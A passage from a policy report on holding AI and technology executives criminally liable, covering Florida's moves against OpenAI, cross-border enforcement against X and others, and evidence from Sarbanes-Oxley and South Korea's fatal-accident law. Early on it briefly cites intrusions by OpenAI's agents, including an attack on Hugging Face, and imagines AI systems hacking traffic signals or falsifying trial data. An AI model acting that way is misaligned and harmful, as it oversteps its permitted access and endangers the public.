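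All of these apply to companies. Uthmeier acknowledged that the state "can't lock up a company behind bars" and said his office was examining how much executives knew about their chatbots' behaviour and how involved they were. But the proposal, as he described it, included no offence that an executive could be charged with. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) noted that his office had not published a bill or specified what knowledge or intent a prosecutor would have to prove. Florida's legislature cannot consider the idea before March 2027 unless the governor or legislators call a special session.

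### The request to halt model development

On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). In the motion, he cites several intrusions by OpenAI's agents, including the attack on Hugging Face, and argues that OpenAI's leaders have publicly endorsed restraints like these and "asked the government to tie them to the mast". *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had recently paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. OpenAI replied that it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

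This request may be riskier for Altman personally than the September proposal. It seeks an order against him as well as the company, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), and a judge can jail someone for contempt of court if they deliberately disobey an injunction. The risk resembles that of a British executive whose company has received a final order from Ofcom, because the crime would be disobeying the order and the state would not have to connect Altman with any shooting. But the order would have to be clear enough to obey, and "independent guardrails" is not very clear.

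By early December 2026, there seemed to be no report that the court had ruled on the injunction, or that Florida had charged anyone at OpenAI or publicly named an individual as a target of the criminal inquiry.

### Arguments for prosecuting executives

*On the Money* (Baker, 2026) compares AI executives who race ahead without adequate safeguards to drunk drivers. The state jails drunk drivers and takes away their licences because they know they are making an accident much more likely. Baker argues that these executives also knowingly endanger others, and do it for money. He expects prosecutors to have plenty of opportunities to bring charges, for example if an AI system hacks a city's traffic signals and causes fatal crashes, or falsifies clinical trial data so that regulators approve a dangerous drug.

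The comparison with drunk driving is a better argument for a new law than for Baker's claim that existing laws are enough. A drunk driver is guilty without hitting anyone because legislators made drunk driving a crime and set a blood alcohol limit. No equivalent limit exists for releasing an AI system. The closest existing offence in Florida is exposing another person to injury through culpable negligence, which carries at most 60 days in jail if nobody is hurt. Among Baker's examples, the responsible corporate officer doctrine might help prosecutors only in the drug trial. Even there, the most likely defendants would be executives of the drug company that sold the medicine, because the food and drug law regulates its product.

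Tsetis says the law made him personally responsible for the safety of the hair growth supplements his company sold. This is broadly right, because American law regulates supplements as food, so *Park* applies to the people who sell them. But his proposal for AI is considerably milder. It would apply to leaders who disregard or hide serious risks, whereas Park was guilty even though he believed a colleague was dealing with the rats.

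The Clean Water Act's offence of "knowing endangerment", which carries up to 15 years in prison, is a possible model. The defendant must knowingly break certain pollution rules and know that this puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. An AI version would address the complaint that *Park* punishes innocent people, but it would need safety rules for an executive to break, which federal law does not yet have.

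### Fair notice, free speech and selective prosecution

People must be able to know in advance what a criminal law forbids. Park had little basis for claiming that the law was unclear, since he knew that food warehouses should not contain rats and the FDA had written to him about it. An AI executive told only to avoid "serious risks" would have to guess how much testing was enough. Under Florida's proposal, it is unclear whether a chatbot that tells a gunman when the student union is busy has taken part in the shooting or only repeated what a campus website says. American courts can strike down a vague criminal law or narrow it. In 2010 the Supreme Court narrowed a fraud statute in the case of Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive of Enron. Legislators could avoid much of this problem by making specific failures criminal, such as releasing a model without a required test.

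Free speech is a more serious obstacle to strict liability for what a chatbot writes. In *Smith v California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a law that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what the books contained. The Court feared that booksellers would sell only books they had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful ones. An AI executive could similarly argue that fear of prosecution would lead companies to restrict their chatbots' lawful answers.

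Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In 2025 the federal judge in Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies declined, at that early stage, to hold that it is. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the Florida shooting, arguing that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. A victim's widow replies that the First Amendment cannot protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Proof of intent would weaken the free speech defence considerably. In *Rice v Paladin* (1997), an appeal court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which had conceded for the purposes of the case that it intended to help murderers. The defence is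 also much weaker when an AI agent breaks into a computer, because the harm does not come from anything a reader learned.

The danger of selective prosecution grows as the offence gets broader. In *Dotterweich*, the Supreme Court trusted prosecutors' good sense to keep the doctrine within reasonable limits. Baker, who prefers to rely on state prosecutors, suggests that the Justice Department might threaten an AI company with charges to force it to pay off President Trump. But most state attorneys general are elected, and one could just as easily target an unpopular company. Florida has concentrated on OpenAI, although most of the chatbots that the Centre for Countering Digital Hate tested would help plan attacks. An executive could fairly object to being the only one charged, but this defence rarely succeeds, because the defendant must show that prosecutors spared similar people and chose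 the defendant for an improper reason, such as race or religion.

### The image tool in the United States

The responsible corporate officer doctrine currently poses little risk to the vice-president who approved the image tool, because the tool is not a food, drug or medical device. The most relevant federal law is the Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to knowingly publish a sexual deepfake of a real person without their consent. It targets the users who post the images. Platforms must also remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, but the Federal Trade Commission enforces that duty through civil proceedings. To convict the vice-president, a prosecutor would have to prove intent to help the users publish, and after *Smith & Wesson* a 3% test result would be far from enough to prove it.

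Suppose Congress instead made it a misdemeanour to supply a tool that produces such images, required no guilty mind, and let courts apply the doctrine. The first fake nude would be enough to convict the vice-president, because the vice-president had the authority to delay the launch. Neither failing to read the test report nor leaving the problem to the safety team would be a defence. The chief executive would probably be guilty as well.

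The impossibility defence would then be hard to apply. No filter stops every attempt, so the vice-president could argue that preventing every fake nude was impossible. The prosecutor would answer that the company could have kept the tool off the market. If courts accepted that argument, almost anyone in charge of a popular image editor would be criminally liable. Congress would therefore need to define an acceptable safeguard, as the EU's nudification ban tries to do, perhaps by requiring the best filter reasonably available.

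Under that standard, the doctrine could distinguish quite well between executives. If a better filter was available and the vice-president launched without it, the vice-president would be guilty. If the chief executive had overruled the vice-president's request to wait for the filter, only the vice-president could argue that they were powerless to prevent the violation.

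## Reaching executives abroad, and whether companies leave

Many of the people who run the largest AI companies live in the United States. If one of them commits a crime under French or British law, French or British police cannot make an arrest on American soil. Their government has to wait for the executive to travel or persuade the American authorities to extradite the executive. When neither has worked, governments have sometimes put pressure on the company's local staff.

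### From the offence to the courtroom

A prosecutor must first show a territorial link between the offence and the country, which is usually easy for online offences. Under article 113-2-1 of the French Penal Code, a crime committed over an electronic network counts as committed in France if the victim lives there. The Online Safety Act covers foreign services with a significant number of British users, and Ofcom (2026) tells companies that they must obey British law wherever they are based. The government's impact assessment, which Smith cites, estimated that the Act would cover 100,000 providers worldwide, only 25,000 of them British.

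The link also limits what a regulator can demand. RPC's *Ofcom fines 4chan for breaches of Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that the Act does not require a platform to restrict what people in other countries see.

The next step is a summons, which someone abroad can easily ignore. Musk and Yaccarino did not answer theirs in April 2026, although prosecutors had arranged to hear other X employees as witnesses the same week, according to Petrequin (2026), in *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk*. Uren (2026), in *Musk Snubs French Authorities*, thinks Musk was unlikely to be arrested as Durov was, partly because Durov is a French citizen and Musk has the US government's support. But French police can arrest foreigners too, and they were able to arrest Durov mainly because his plane had landed near Paris. Uren sensibly advises Musk's lawyers to keep him away from Paris.

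If French judges issue an arrest warrant, they can extend it to the rest of the European Union. For 32 categories of crime, including child pornography and computer crime, other member states must generally act on a European arrest warrant without checking whether the conduct is a crime under their own law. This exemption applies only if the maximum sentence in the issuing state is at least three years. A European warrant would make it risky for Musk to visit Tesla's factory near Berlin. There seemed to be no report of such a warrant by early December 2026.

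Outside Europe, the prosecutor needs extradition. In the United States, a judge checks the request against the treaty and the evidence, and the secretary of state then decides whether to surrender the person. This can take years even between friendly governments. New Zealand police arrested Kim Dotcom, founder of the file-sharing site Megaupload, at American request in January 2012, but the justice minister did not sign the extradition order until August 2024.

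A court may also try an executive in absence. French courts can try a properly summoned defendant who stays away, and English judges can, with caution, try one who has deliberately avoided the trial. In *Sejdovic v Italy* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights held that someone convicted without knowing of the proceedings must normally be able to get a fresh trial. A conviction in absence would let France collect a fine from any assets the executive has there, but the executive would serve a prison sentence only after travelling to a country willing to arrest them.

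### Dual criminality

Most extradition treaties require dual criminality, meaning the conduct must be a crime in both countries. The American treaties with Britain and France also require that both countries can punish it with at least a year in prison. Courts look at what the person did, so the two countries can have different names for the offence. Dotcom argued that his alleged copyright offences were not crimes in New Zealand. The Supreme Court there rejected most of this argument in 2020 and allowed extradition on 12 of the 13 counts.

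The offences that French and British prosecutors could bring against technology executives vary greatly on this test:

| Conduct | Where it is an offence | Would it probably be a crime in the United States? |
|---|---|---|
| Lying to investors about a product | Britain and France | Yes, as fraud |
| Helping users to share child abuse images or sexual deepfakes | France, as complicity | Only if the executive meant to help them |
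| Denying the Holocaust | France | No, because the First Amendment protects it |
| Distorting the company's own recommendation algorithm | France, on the prosecutors' reading | Probably not, because hacking laws mostly concern people without authorisation |
| Defying an Ofcom order about intimate images | Britain | No, because the similar American duty on platforms is civil |
| Supplying a nudification tool | Britain | Apparently not under federal law |

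Fraud is therefore the easiest of these crimes to pursue across borders. Britain extradited Mike Lynch, the founder of the software company Autonomy, to the United States in May 2023 on charges of deceiving the company that bought it. An American jury acquitted him a year later.

The table helps explain why Henrietta Ronson, a criminal lawyer quoted in New Law Journal's *Making tech execs criminally liable* (2026), expected Britain's intimate-image offence to be "more symbolic than substantive". Ronson thought it would probably make companies comply faster, but many of the people who decide how a platform works live outside the country. Her prediction is right for an executive who never visits Britain. But many technology executives do visit, and being unable to attend meetings in London safely is a loss for a founder even if no court ever sentences them.

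### Opposition from the US government

The US government can refuse to help even where the conduct is a crime in both countries. In April 2026 the Justice Department turned down French requests for assistance in the X investigation. In its letter, which the Wall Street Journal obtained, the department accused France of trying to regulate "a public square for the free expression of ideas" in a way contrary to the First Amendment, according to Uren. The department also called the case an attempt at "wrongfully regulating through prosecution" an American company's business, Petrequin reports. Musk welcomed the refusal.

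The Paris prosecutors said they had no knowledge of the letter and that the French constitution guaranteed the independence of the judiciary (CP24's *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe* (2026)). Their answer addresses the accusation of political interference but not the free speech objection. The Justice Department's argument is much stronger for Holocaust denial and the ranking of posts than for child abuse images, which American law also bans. By refusing the whole request, the department made it harder for France to get evidence even about conduct that both countries punish.

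The refusal does not end the French case. Investigators can still use what they took from X's Paris offices and question anyone who comes to France. But the decisions about Grok's filters were probably made in the United States, where most of the emails and witnesses are likely to be.

### Collecting fines from companies overseas

Ofcom has had similar trouble collecting its fines. If a company has assets in Britain, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send in bailiffs. Otherwise, Griffiths explains, Ofcom often needs foreign police or private specialists to find people and assets, and then a foreign court willing to recognise the British judgment. American courts traditionally refuse to collect another country's penalties. The message board 4chan, which Ofcom has fined, sued the regulator in an American court in August 2025, arguing that Ofcom's demands violated the First Amendment.

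Some providers have organised themselves to avoid enforcement, for example by incorporating in places where public registers contain little information about who owns a company. AVS, a pornography company that Ofcom fined in 2025, used an address in Belize where many companies appeared to be registered without having offices there. The BBC asked whether AVS knew about the fine, according to Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom fines adult website provider* (2025).

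Personal liability, which its supporters sometimes present as the answer to unpaid fines, can help against a known executive who travels. It cannot help against a company like AVS, because if Ofcom cannot find anyone to bill, the police are unlikely to find anyone to arrest. A court order that cuts off a site's payments, advertising or British visitors works without a defendant. Ofcom cannot currently seek such an order merely because a company has not paid a fine, and Griffiths suggests that Parliament change this.

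### Requiring a local officer

A government can also require a company to keep someone within its jurisdiction. India's Information Technology Rules, issued in February 2021, require this of social media companies with more than five million registered users in the country. Each company had three months to appoint three residents of India: a chief compliance officer, a contact available to the police around the clock, and a complaints officer. The chief compliance officer must be a senior employee and can be personally liable if the company fails to take the required care over users' content. A company that disobeys the rules also loses its hosting exemption.

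Twitter missed the deadline. In June, police in Uttar Pradesh summoned Manish Maheshwari, the head of its Indian business, over a video users had posted of an attack on an elderly Muslim man. Maheshwari said he had no control over content, and a court in another state set aside the summons in July. By August, Twitter had appointed permanent officers and moved Maheshwari to a job in the United States. The government then told the Delhi High Court that the company appeared to be complying. The rules worked in that sense, but the officers' personal liability was only part of the pressure, because Twitter also wanted to recover its hosting exemption.

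The EU has a milder version. Under article 13 of the Digital Services Act, an online service with no base in the EU must appoint a legal representative there, who can be held liable for the service's breaches. The representative can be a firm, so the rule does not necessarily expose any individual to liability.

Prosecuting a local officer is fair only if they can change the product. A compliance officer in Delhi who must ask engineers in California to remove a post has little control over the result, but may go to prison if the engineers refuse.

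### Threatening local staff: Russia in 2021

In September 2021, Russia used threats against employees to make Apple and Google remove an opposition app during a parliamentary election. Allies of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny had made the app, which recommended the candidates most likely to defeat the ruling party. A Russian court had declared his organisations extremist in June, and the authorities told the companies to remove the app from their stores.

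Both companies removed the app on 17 September, the first day of voting. The New York Times reported at the time that officials had threatened to prosecute named employees in Russia. In March 2022, The Washington Post reported that agents had gone to the Moscow home of Google's most senior executive there and given her 24 hours to have the app removed or go to prison. Google moved her to a hotel, but the agents found her there, and the app was gone within hours.

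The Russian government got what it wanted in a day, after months of demands to the companies had failed. It had little reason to care whether the executive was guilty of anything, because she was useful as a hostage even if she had no say over the app store.

### Threatening local staff: Brazil in 2024

In Brazil, a similar threat made X close its office. The dispute concerned accounts accused of intimidating police officers. One had published photographs of an investigator with his wife and young son, according to an order by Brazil's Supreme Court. The judge in charge of the case, Alexandre de Moraes, recounts the early orders in the written opinion Moraes (2024):

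- On 7 August, he ordered X to block the accounts within two hours or pay R$50,000 (about $9,000) a day. X did not block them, and court officials then failed to reach its legal representative.
- On 16 August, he gave X another 24 hours. If it still refused, its Brazilian administrator would face arrest, a personal fine of R$20,000 a day and removal from her post.
- On 17 August, X announced that it was closing its Brazilian operations to protect its staff, who it said had no control over blocking content.

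X dismissed about 30 people, according to Brazilian reports cited in Peoples Dispatch's *Elon Musk shuts down X office in Brazil*. It kept the service running (ABC News, *X announces suspension of Brazil operations*). But Brazilian law requires internet companies to have a legal representative in the country, and X missed another deadline to name one (DW, *Brazil may soon shut down Musk's X after deadline expires*, 2024).

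On 30 August, Moraes ordered internet providers to block X. He also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, Musk's satellite internet business, and the government took about R$18 million from the two companies to cover fines. X then appointed a representative, blocked the user accounts at issue and paid what it still owed. Brazilians could use X again from 8 October.

After the threat of arrest, there was no one left whom Moraes could arrest, and X did not block the accounts until it had lost one of its largest markets. Telegram likewise named a representative only after the court suspended it in 2022 for lacking one, and the court then allowed it back, according to Congresso em Foco's *1ª Turma do STF decide nesta segunda se mantém ou derruba suspensão*. In March 2026, Moraes closed a criminal investigation of Musk himself over the dispute, without charges, after the prosecutor general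 found no evidence to support it.

### The same power in the hands of censors

Officials in Russia and Brazil had very different aims, but both tried to control a foreign company by threatening an employee. In February 2021, shortly before it issued the new rules, India's government similarly warned that Twitter staff could go to prison if the company did not block accounts linked to farmers' protests. Twitter took action against more than 500 accounts but refused to block those of journalists and politicians.

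The House Judiciary Committee of the US Congress argues that Moraes's orders were censorship too. It reports that his takedown orders to platforms often targeted critics of Brazil's Supreme Court and applied worldwide, so they also restricted what Americans could read. In July 2025 the US government imposed financial sanctions on Moraes, accusing him of ordering arbitrary detentions and suppressing free speech. It lifted them that December.

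*How Brazil's X ban signals growing control over online free speech*, from the American libertarian group Reason Foundation, argues more narrowly that Brazilian law rules out a criminal charge of disobedience when a lighter sanction, such as a fine, is available. Moraes had already fined X without success, but he gave the fine only a few days to work before threatening the administrator, and X could not appeal to any higher court. The block that followed also cut off millions of users who had done nothing wrong. The Inter-American Law Review notes that the region's human rights commission considers blocking whole platforms an extreme measure that must meet strict legal requirements.

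A democratic government can reduce the risk of abuse by publishing its orders, allowing an appeal before anyone is arrested, and charging only people who could have obeyed. The British offence of defying Ofcom meets most of these conditions. But if a country requires every company to keep an employee there who is vulnerable to arrest, its next government will inherit that power and may remove the safeguards.

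### What companies do when they leave

Opponents of personal liability often warn that it will drive companies away. A company can move its headquarters, close a local office, block users in a country or delay a product there, and these options differ greatly in cost.

Moving the headquarters is the most serious form of departure and the hardest to attribute to personal liability. There seems to be no documented case of an AI company doing so because its executives feared prosecution. When Musk announced in 2024 that X would leave San Francisco for Texas, he blamed a Californian law about transgender pupils. Manus, a company that makes AI agents, moved from China to Singapore in 2025, and reports linked the move to American restrictions on investment and chips. OpenAI warned in August 2024 that a Californian safety bill, SB 1047, would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state,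 but the governor vetoed the bill, so the prediction was never tested. Several large platforms have kept their European headquarters in Dublin even though Ireland has an offence that applies to senior managers.

X's withdrawal from Brazil is the clearest example of personal liability closing an office, because the company gave the threat of arrest as its reason and left the next day. But X was already in a political fight with the court, while Moraes records that Google and Meta blocked accounts on time when ordered to. The person threatened was also an administrator who, according to X, could not do what the judge wanted. The case is therefore weak evidence of how companies would respond to a law that punishes executives for their own decisions. Other offices have closed for financial reasons. Google's Russian subsidiary filed for bankruptcy in 2022 after the authorities seized its bank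 account.

Blocking users is much more common. Griffiths mentions services that return to compliance by cutting off British users, although they could easily restore access. Civitai, a site for sharing AI image models, blocked British users in July 2025, citing the burden of the Online Safety Act and the risk of penalties. The image-sharing site Imgur did the same that September, after the data protection regulator said it planned to fine Imgur's parent company. Fines and compliance costs seem to explain most of these withdrawals.

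Personal liability may matter more to people who run a website without a company to absorb the cost. Dee Kitchen, who hosted about 300 small British forums, announced in December 2024 that the forums would close, and complained of a disproportionate personal liability. The fear was mainly of fines, which the person running the sites would have to pay, not of prison.

Companies have delayed launches mostly in response to rules on competition and data. Meta held back its social network Threads from the EU until December 2023, five months after the American launch, because it was unsure how to comply with the Digital Markets Act. Apple cited the same law when it withheld AI features from European iPhones in 2024, and released them the following spring. The law's penalties are fines on companies, not prison sentences, so the threat of prison did not cause these delays.

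### Foreign companies and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is a larger test of whether companies leave. Congress passed it after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It required chief executives and finance chiefs to personally certify their companies' accounts, and those who deliberately certified false ones could go to prison. It also required expensive checks on internal controls. The Act applied to foreign companies whose shares traded on American exchanges, but they could avoid it by listing elsewhere.

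At least one company has stayed out of a foreign market because of personal liability. In October 2002, the German car maker Porsche abandoned its plan to list in New York. It objected to making two managers swear to the accounts when German law makes the whole management board responsible for them.

American exchanges attracted fewer foreign companies in the years that followed, and nearly all of the world's largest share offerings in 2005 took place elsewhere. Critics blamed the Act, but stock markets in other countries were also improving, so researchers had to work out which companies would have listed in New York without the Act.

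*Regulation and Bonding* (Piotroski and Srinivasan, 2008) compared foreign companies that listed on American and London exchanges between 1995 and 2006, accounting for differences between the companies. Large companies were as likely to choose an American exchange after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as before. Smaller companies choosing between Nasdaq and London's junior market became less likely to choose Nasdaq. Piotroski and Srinivasan concluded that small companies were less able to afford the costs the Act added.

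Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz (2009), in *Has New York Become Less Competitive than London in Global Markets?*, found even less effect. They studied foreign listings in both cities from 1990 to 2005. Listings fell in New York and on London's main market, and changes in the kinds of companies available to list explained the decline. Investors continued to value companies with an American listing more highly than similar companies without one.

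Other evidence shows that the Act had a cost. Litvak (2007), in *The Effect of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on Non-US Companies Cross-Listed in the US*, compared foreign companies subject to the Act with exempt ones. When news suggested that the Act would fully apply to foreign companies, the covered companies' share prices fell relative to the others. Investors apparently expected the Act to do more harm than good, at least at first.

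Foreign companies already listed in America initially found it hard to stop reporting to the regulator, because they generally had to show that they had fewer than 300 American shareholders. In 2007 the regulator let companies leave if no more than 5% of worldwide trading in their shares took place in America, and many did. In *Why Do Foreign Firms Leave U.S. Equity Markets?* (2010), Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz found that the companies that left tended to be growing slowly and to need little new money from investors. These traits explained the departures better than the cost of complying with the Act did.

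These studies cannot show how much personal liability mattered, because the Act introduced the certificates and the costly controls together. If anything, the pattern suggests that the controls mattered more, since executives can go to prison at companies of any size, but small companies find the controls harder to afford. The findings suggest that a country with a valuable market can impose both personal liability and costly controls without losing many large companies.

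### What this means for AI companies

Leaving a stock exchange is much easier than moving an AI company. A company that delists keeps its factories, staff and customers, while a leading AI developer that left the United States would have to replace data centres and persuade hundreds of researchers to move. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked was in the United States. An established developer would therefore find it difficult to escape an American law that held executives liable, though founders of new companies could start elsewhere. Moving would not fully protect an executive who still sold to Americans, as the Dotcom case shows.

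A smaller country is in a weaker position. An AI company can serve British users from servers abroad and cut them off quickly, so Britain is more likely to lose the service than a headquarters. Suppose the company behind the image tool makes £20 million a year in Britain and could satisfy Ofcom with a £2 million filter. If it faced only fines, it would have good reason to build the filter and stay. But an executive who risks two years in prison if the filter fails does not personally keep the £20 million, and may prefer to withdraw. Personal liability could therefore drive out a profitable product, particularly if the law does not make clear which safeguards are enough.

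The vice-president who approved the tool would be hard to prosecute in London while living in California. Supplying it might be an offence under section 99 of the Crime and Policing Act, but without an equivalent American crime, Britain could not expect the United States to extradite them. The vice-president would mainly have to stay out of Britain. If the government instead threatened to prosecute the head of the company's ten-person London office, who cannot change the tool, the company's easiest response would be to close the office and keep selling the tool online.

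## Whether personal liability raises spending on safety

An executive who might go to prison over a dangerous product can take it off the market or pay to make it safer. Supporters of personal liability are counting on executives to choose the second. Economists have worked out fairly precisely when executives would do so, and several countries have tried personal liability, mostly in industries much older than AI. Their experience suggests that companies facing such laws hire more safety staff and write more procedures, but the evidence that fewer people get hurt as a result is much weaker.

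### Why fining the company may not be enough

A company that has to pay for all the harm it causes has a good reason to prevent it, but some companies cannot pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models people and firms whose assets are smaller than the harm they might do. A company worth €100m loses everything whether it causes €100m of harm or €2bn, so the larger figure gives it no extra reason to be careful. A legal cap on fines has much the same effect on a company that could pay more.

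Even a company that pays in full for every accident may still fail to get its employees to take care, because often the worst it can do to a careless one is dismiss them. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, give an example. An employee can cut the chance of a $500,000 accident from 4% to 1% by taking care, which costs the employee the equivalent of $2,000 in effort. This is worth doing because it avoids $15,000 of expected harm. But if the company can only withhold wages of about $32,000 after an accident, taking care saves the employee 3% of that, or $970, which is less than the $2,000 of effort, so the employee doesn't do it.

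Suppose the state can also fine the employee $100,000, which the company could not have collected. Taking care then saves the employee 3% of about $133,000, or $4,000, which makes it worth the effort. The company pays $1,000 more in expected wages because the job has become riskier, but its total cost per unit still falls from $50,000 to $38,000.

The same reasoning extends to prison for people who could not pay a large enough fine. Prison is expensive for society, so Polinsky and Shavell would threaten it only for employees who fall below a set standard of care. If courts made no mistakes, the threat could lead employees to meet the standard without anyone going to prison. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992), who studied penalties for environmental damage, also treat prison as a second-best option when a person's limited assets or a legal maximum makes fines too weak.

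Some founders of AI companies have billions of dollars, so a large personal fine could hurt them without the expense of imprisonment. Polinsky and Shavell assumed in their 1993 article that even chief executives were unlikely to have several million dollars, which is out of date for the technology industry.

### An AI company's decision

Suppose an AI company with an annual turnover of €10bn could spend €40m a year on safety work that would cut the yearly chance of a €2bn harm from 10% to 4%. The spending would be worthwhile for society because it would reduce expected harm by €120m a year.

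For most breaches by a company of this size, the AI Act caps the fine at 3% of turnover, which here is €300m. Regulators impose the fine after only half of such harms, because the other cases are too hard to prove. The safety work therefore saves the company 6% × 50% × €300m, or €9m, in expected fines. The work costs €40m and would leave the company €31m worse off, so the company does not do it.

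An executive who owns 1% of the shares bears €0.31m of that loss. Suppose this executive would give up €50m to avoid prison, and *q* is the chance of being convicted and imprisoned after a harm. The safety work is then worth 6% × *q* × €50m to them, or €3m × *q*, which exceeds €0.31m when *q* is above about 10%.

A founder with 20% of the shares bears €6.2m of the loss. Even certain imprisonment after a harm would make the safety work worth only €3m to the founder, so no chance of conviction is high enough to make the founder choose it. But a founder that rich would probably pay far more than €50m to stay out of prison, in which case a high enough chance of conviction could.

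| Executive's share of the company | Value of avoiding prison | Who can be convicted after a harm | Chance of conviction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | €50m | Any executive | About 10% |
| 1% | €50m | Only one who skipped the safety work | About 6% |
| 20% | €50m | Any executive | None is high enough |
| 20% | €500m | Any executive | About 21% |

The calculation assumes that the executive decides alone, cares only about the value of the shares and about prison, and treats a 10% chance of losing €50m as a loss of €5m. It also leaves out damages claims and lost customers, which would give the company more reason to act.

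The least realistic assumption in the basic case is that doing the safety work does not affect whether a court convicts the executive. If courts convict only executives who skipped the work, doing it removes an expected loss of 10% × *q* × €50m. The necessary chance of conviction then falls to about 6%, as the table shows. Polinsky and Shavell prefer a standard of care because the same sentence deters more if taking care gives complete protection.

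Legislators could also raise the company's fine. If regulators still imposed the fine half the time, raising it above about €1.33bn would make the safety work profitable for the company without any threat of prison. Personal liability therefore adds most when a company is too poor to pay or the law caps its fine, and when its managers own few shares. A government that thinks its fines are too low should probably raise them first.

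### South Korea's law on fatal accidents

South Korea has made the largest recent attempt to improve safety by threatening chief executives with prison. Its Serious Accidents Punishment Act took effect on 27 January 2022 for businesses with at least 50 employees and for large construction projects. Since January 2024 it has also covered businesses with 5 to 49 employees. If someone dies because the manager in charge of a business failed to set up proper safety measures, that manager faces at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won (about $700,000). KLRI's English text of the *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* extends the duty to contractors' workers where the business actually controls the workplace.

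Large companies began spending more on safety before the Act applied to them. Choi and Hwang report in *Companies Busy 'Expanding Safety Organizations' Ahead of Serious Accident Punishment Act Enforcement* that, two months beforehand, Dongkuk Steel had expanded its safety staff by 40% and Hyundai Heavy Industries by 20%, and other steel and construction companies had set up safety teams that reported directly to the chief executive. These are journalists' examples and not a representative sample, but the timing makes it very likely that the Act contributed to these changes.

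Some of the effort went into protecting the chief executive from prosecution. Asia Economy's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* quotes a complaint that everyone on site was busy producing paperwork for this purpose. A signed inspection form can help a manager in court even if nobody inspected the scaffolding.

Official figures on deaths, which NewsTomato's *3분기 산재 사망 첫 300명대…'역대 최저'* (2026) reports for the first nine months of each year, look encouraging at first:

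| January to September | Deaths in workplace accidents |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 510 |
| 2023 | 459 |
| 2024 | 443 |
| 2025 | 457 |
| 2026 | 366 |

But this series began in the year the Act took effect, and deaths had already been falling for decades. *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea* (Kang, 2022) gives an older series in which deaths fell from 1,476 in 2000 to 828 in 2021, or about 2.7% a year, while the number of insured workers doubled. Deaths in the newer series fell by about 3.6% a year from 2022 to 2025, but the two series count deaths differently, so such a small difference means little. When deaths in 2023 were 7.1% lower than in 2022, the government declined to credit the Act, according to Daum's *Fewer workers die at industrial sites*.

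The sharp drop in 2026 probably has another cause. The labour ministry attributes it to more inspections of dangerous sites and prevention work on jobs such as roofing, as 김 (2026) reports in *산재 사망 20% 줄었는데 제조업은 ‘역주행’…50인 이상 사업장 사망 31% 급증*. Deaths from falls dropped by 75, out of a total drop of 91, which fits that explanation. The Act's extension to smaller businesses was already in force in 2025, when deaths rose by 3.2%, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Uptick in workplace fatalities wrongfoots Lee's 'war on industrial accidents'*.

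Deaths at manufacturers with at least 50 employees, which the Act has covered from the start, rose from 55 to 72 in 2026. A fire that killed 14 people and an explosion that killed five account for the entire increase. One or two disasters can therefore determine a year's figures, and any attempt to measure whether a law prevents rare catastrophes caused by AI would have the same problem.

A study by Park, Woo and Lee in the *American Journal of Industrial Medicine* accounts better for the long decline. It compares changes in injury, disease and death rates between 2017 and 2023 at businesses the Act covered and businesses it did not yet cover. If the Act worked quickly, the covered businesses should have improved more. The researchers found no statistically significant fall in injuries or deaths nationwide. Disease rates in construction did fall significantly (a coefficient of −0.067), but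 many occupational diseases take years to develop, so this may partly reflect changes in reporting. With only two years of data under the Act, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on deaths.

### The threat that Korean executives faced

Korean courts have rarely sent anyone to prison under the Act. By June 2026, they had reached first verdicts on 228 defendants, including companies (장, 2026, *중대재해로 사람 죽어도 10명 중 9명 ‘집행유예’*). They gave 107 defendants prison terms but suspended 98 of them. Of the 85 managers whose sentences had become final, three went to prison. Companies with final convictions paid an average fine of 98 million won (about $70,000), 2% of the maximum.

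Asia Economy reported that in 2025 the National Assembly's research service examined all 1,252 cases and found that 73% were unresolved and that the acquittal rate was more than three times that of ordinary criminal cases.

In the AI example, the executive with 1% of the shares needed a 10% chance of prison after a harm. In Korea, only 3.5% of managers with final sentences went to prison, and most fatal accidents have not led to a conviction at all. Supporters of the Act can fairly say that Korea has tested the threat of prison only with courts that seldom impose it. But even a suspended sentence means a trial and a criminal record, so Korean executives still had a good deal to fear. A better test may come soon if the Supreme Court's sentencing commission adopts the guidelines it considered in September, which would set a normal range of 18 months to four years for a fatal accident.

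Executives may also lack the control that the Act relies on. The Korea Times (2025) reports that layers of subcontracting pass the most dangerous work to small firms and temporary workers, and that there are too few inspectors for the number of workplaces. Park and Hahn (2024), in *Can the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Reduce Serious Accidents?*, use game theory to show that harsher punishment of executives does not guarantee fewer accidents, because the result also depends on how much control executives have over workers.

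Personal liability is in some ways more likely to raise safety spending at an AI company than at a construction company, because AI executives have more direct control over some risks. The head of a construction company cannot check every ladder, but a vice-president at an AI company can delay the launch of an image tool, and one filter covers every user. Executives have much less control over what users try or what a capable AI agent does during a test.

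### Bankers who risked their own money

The best evidence that personal liability changes decisions comes from American banking history. In the nineteenth century, creditors could often take a married banker's household wealth, including what his wife had brought to the marriage. New laws then protected the wife's property, but only for couples who married after the change. Two bankers in the same state could therefore have very different amounts at stake, depending on when they married.

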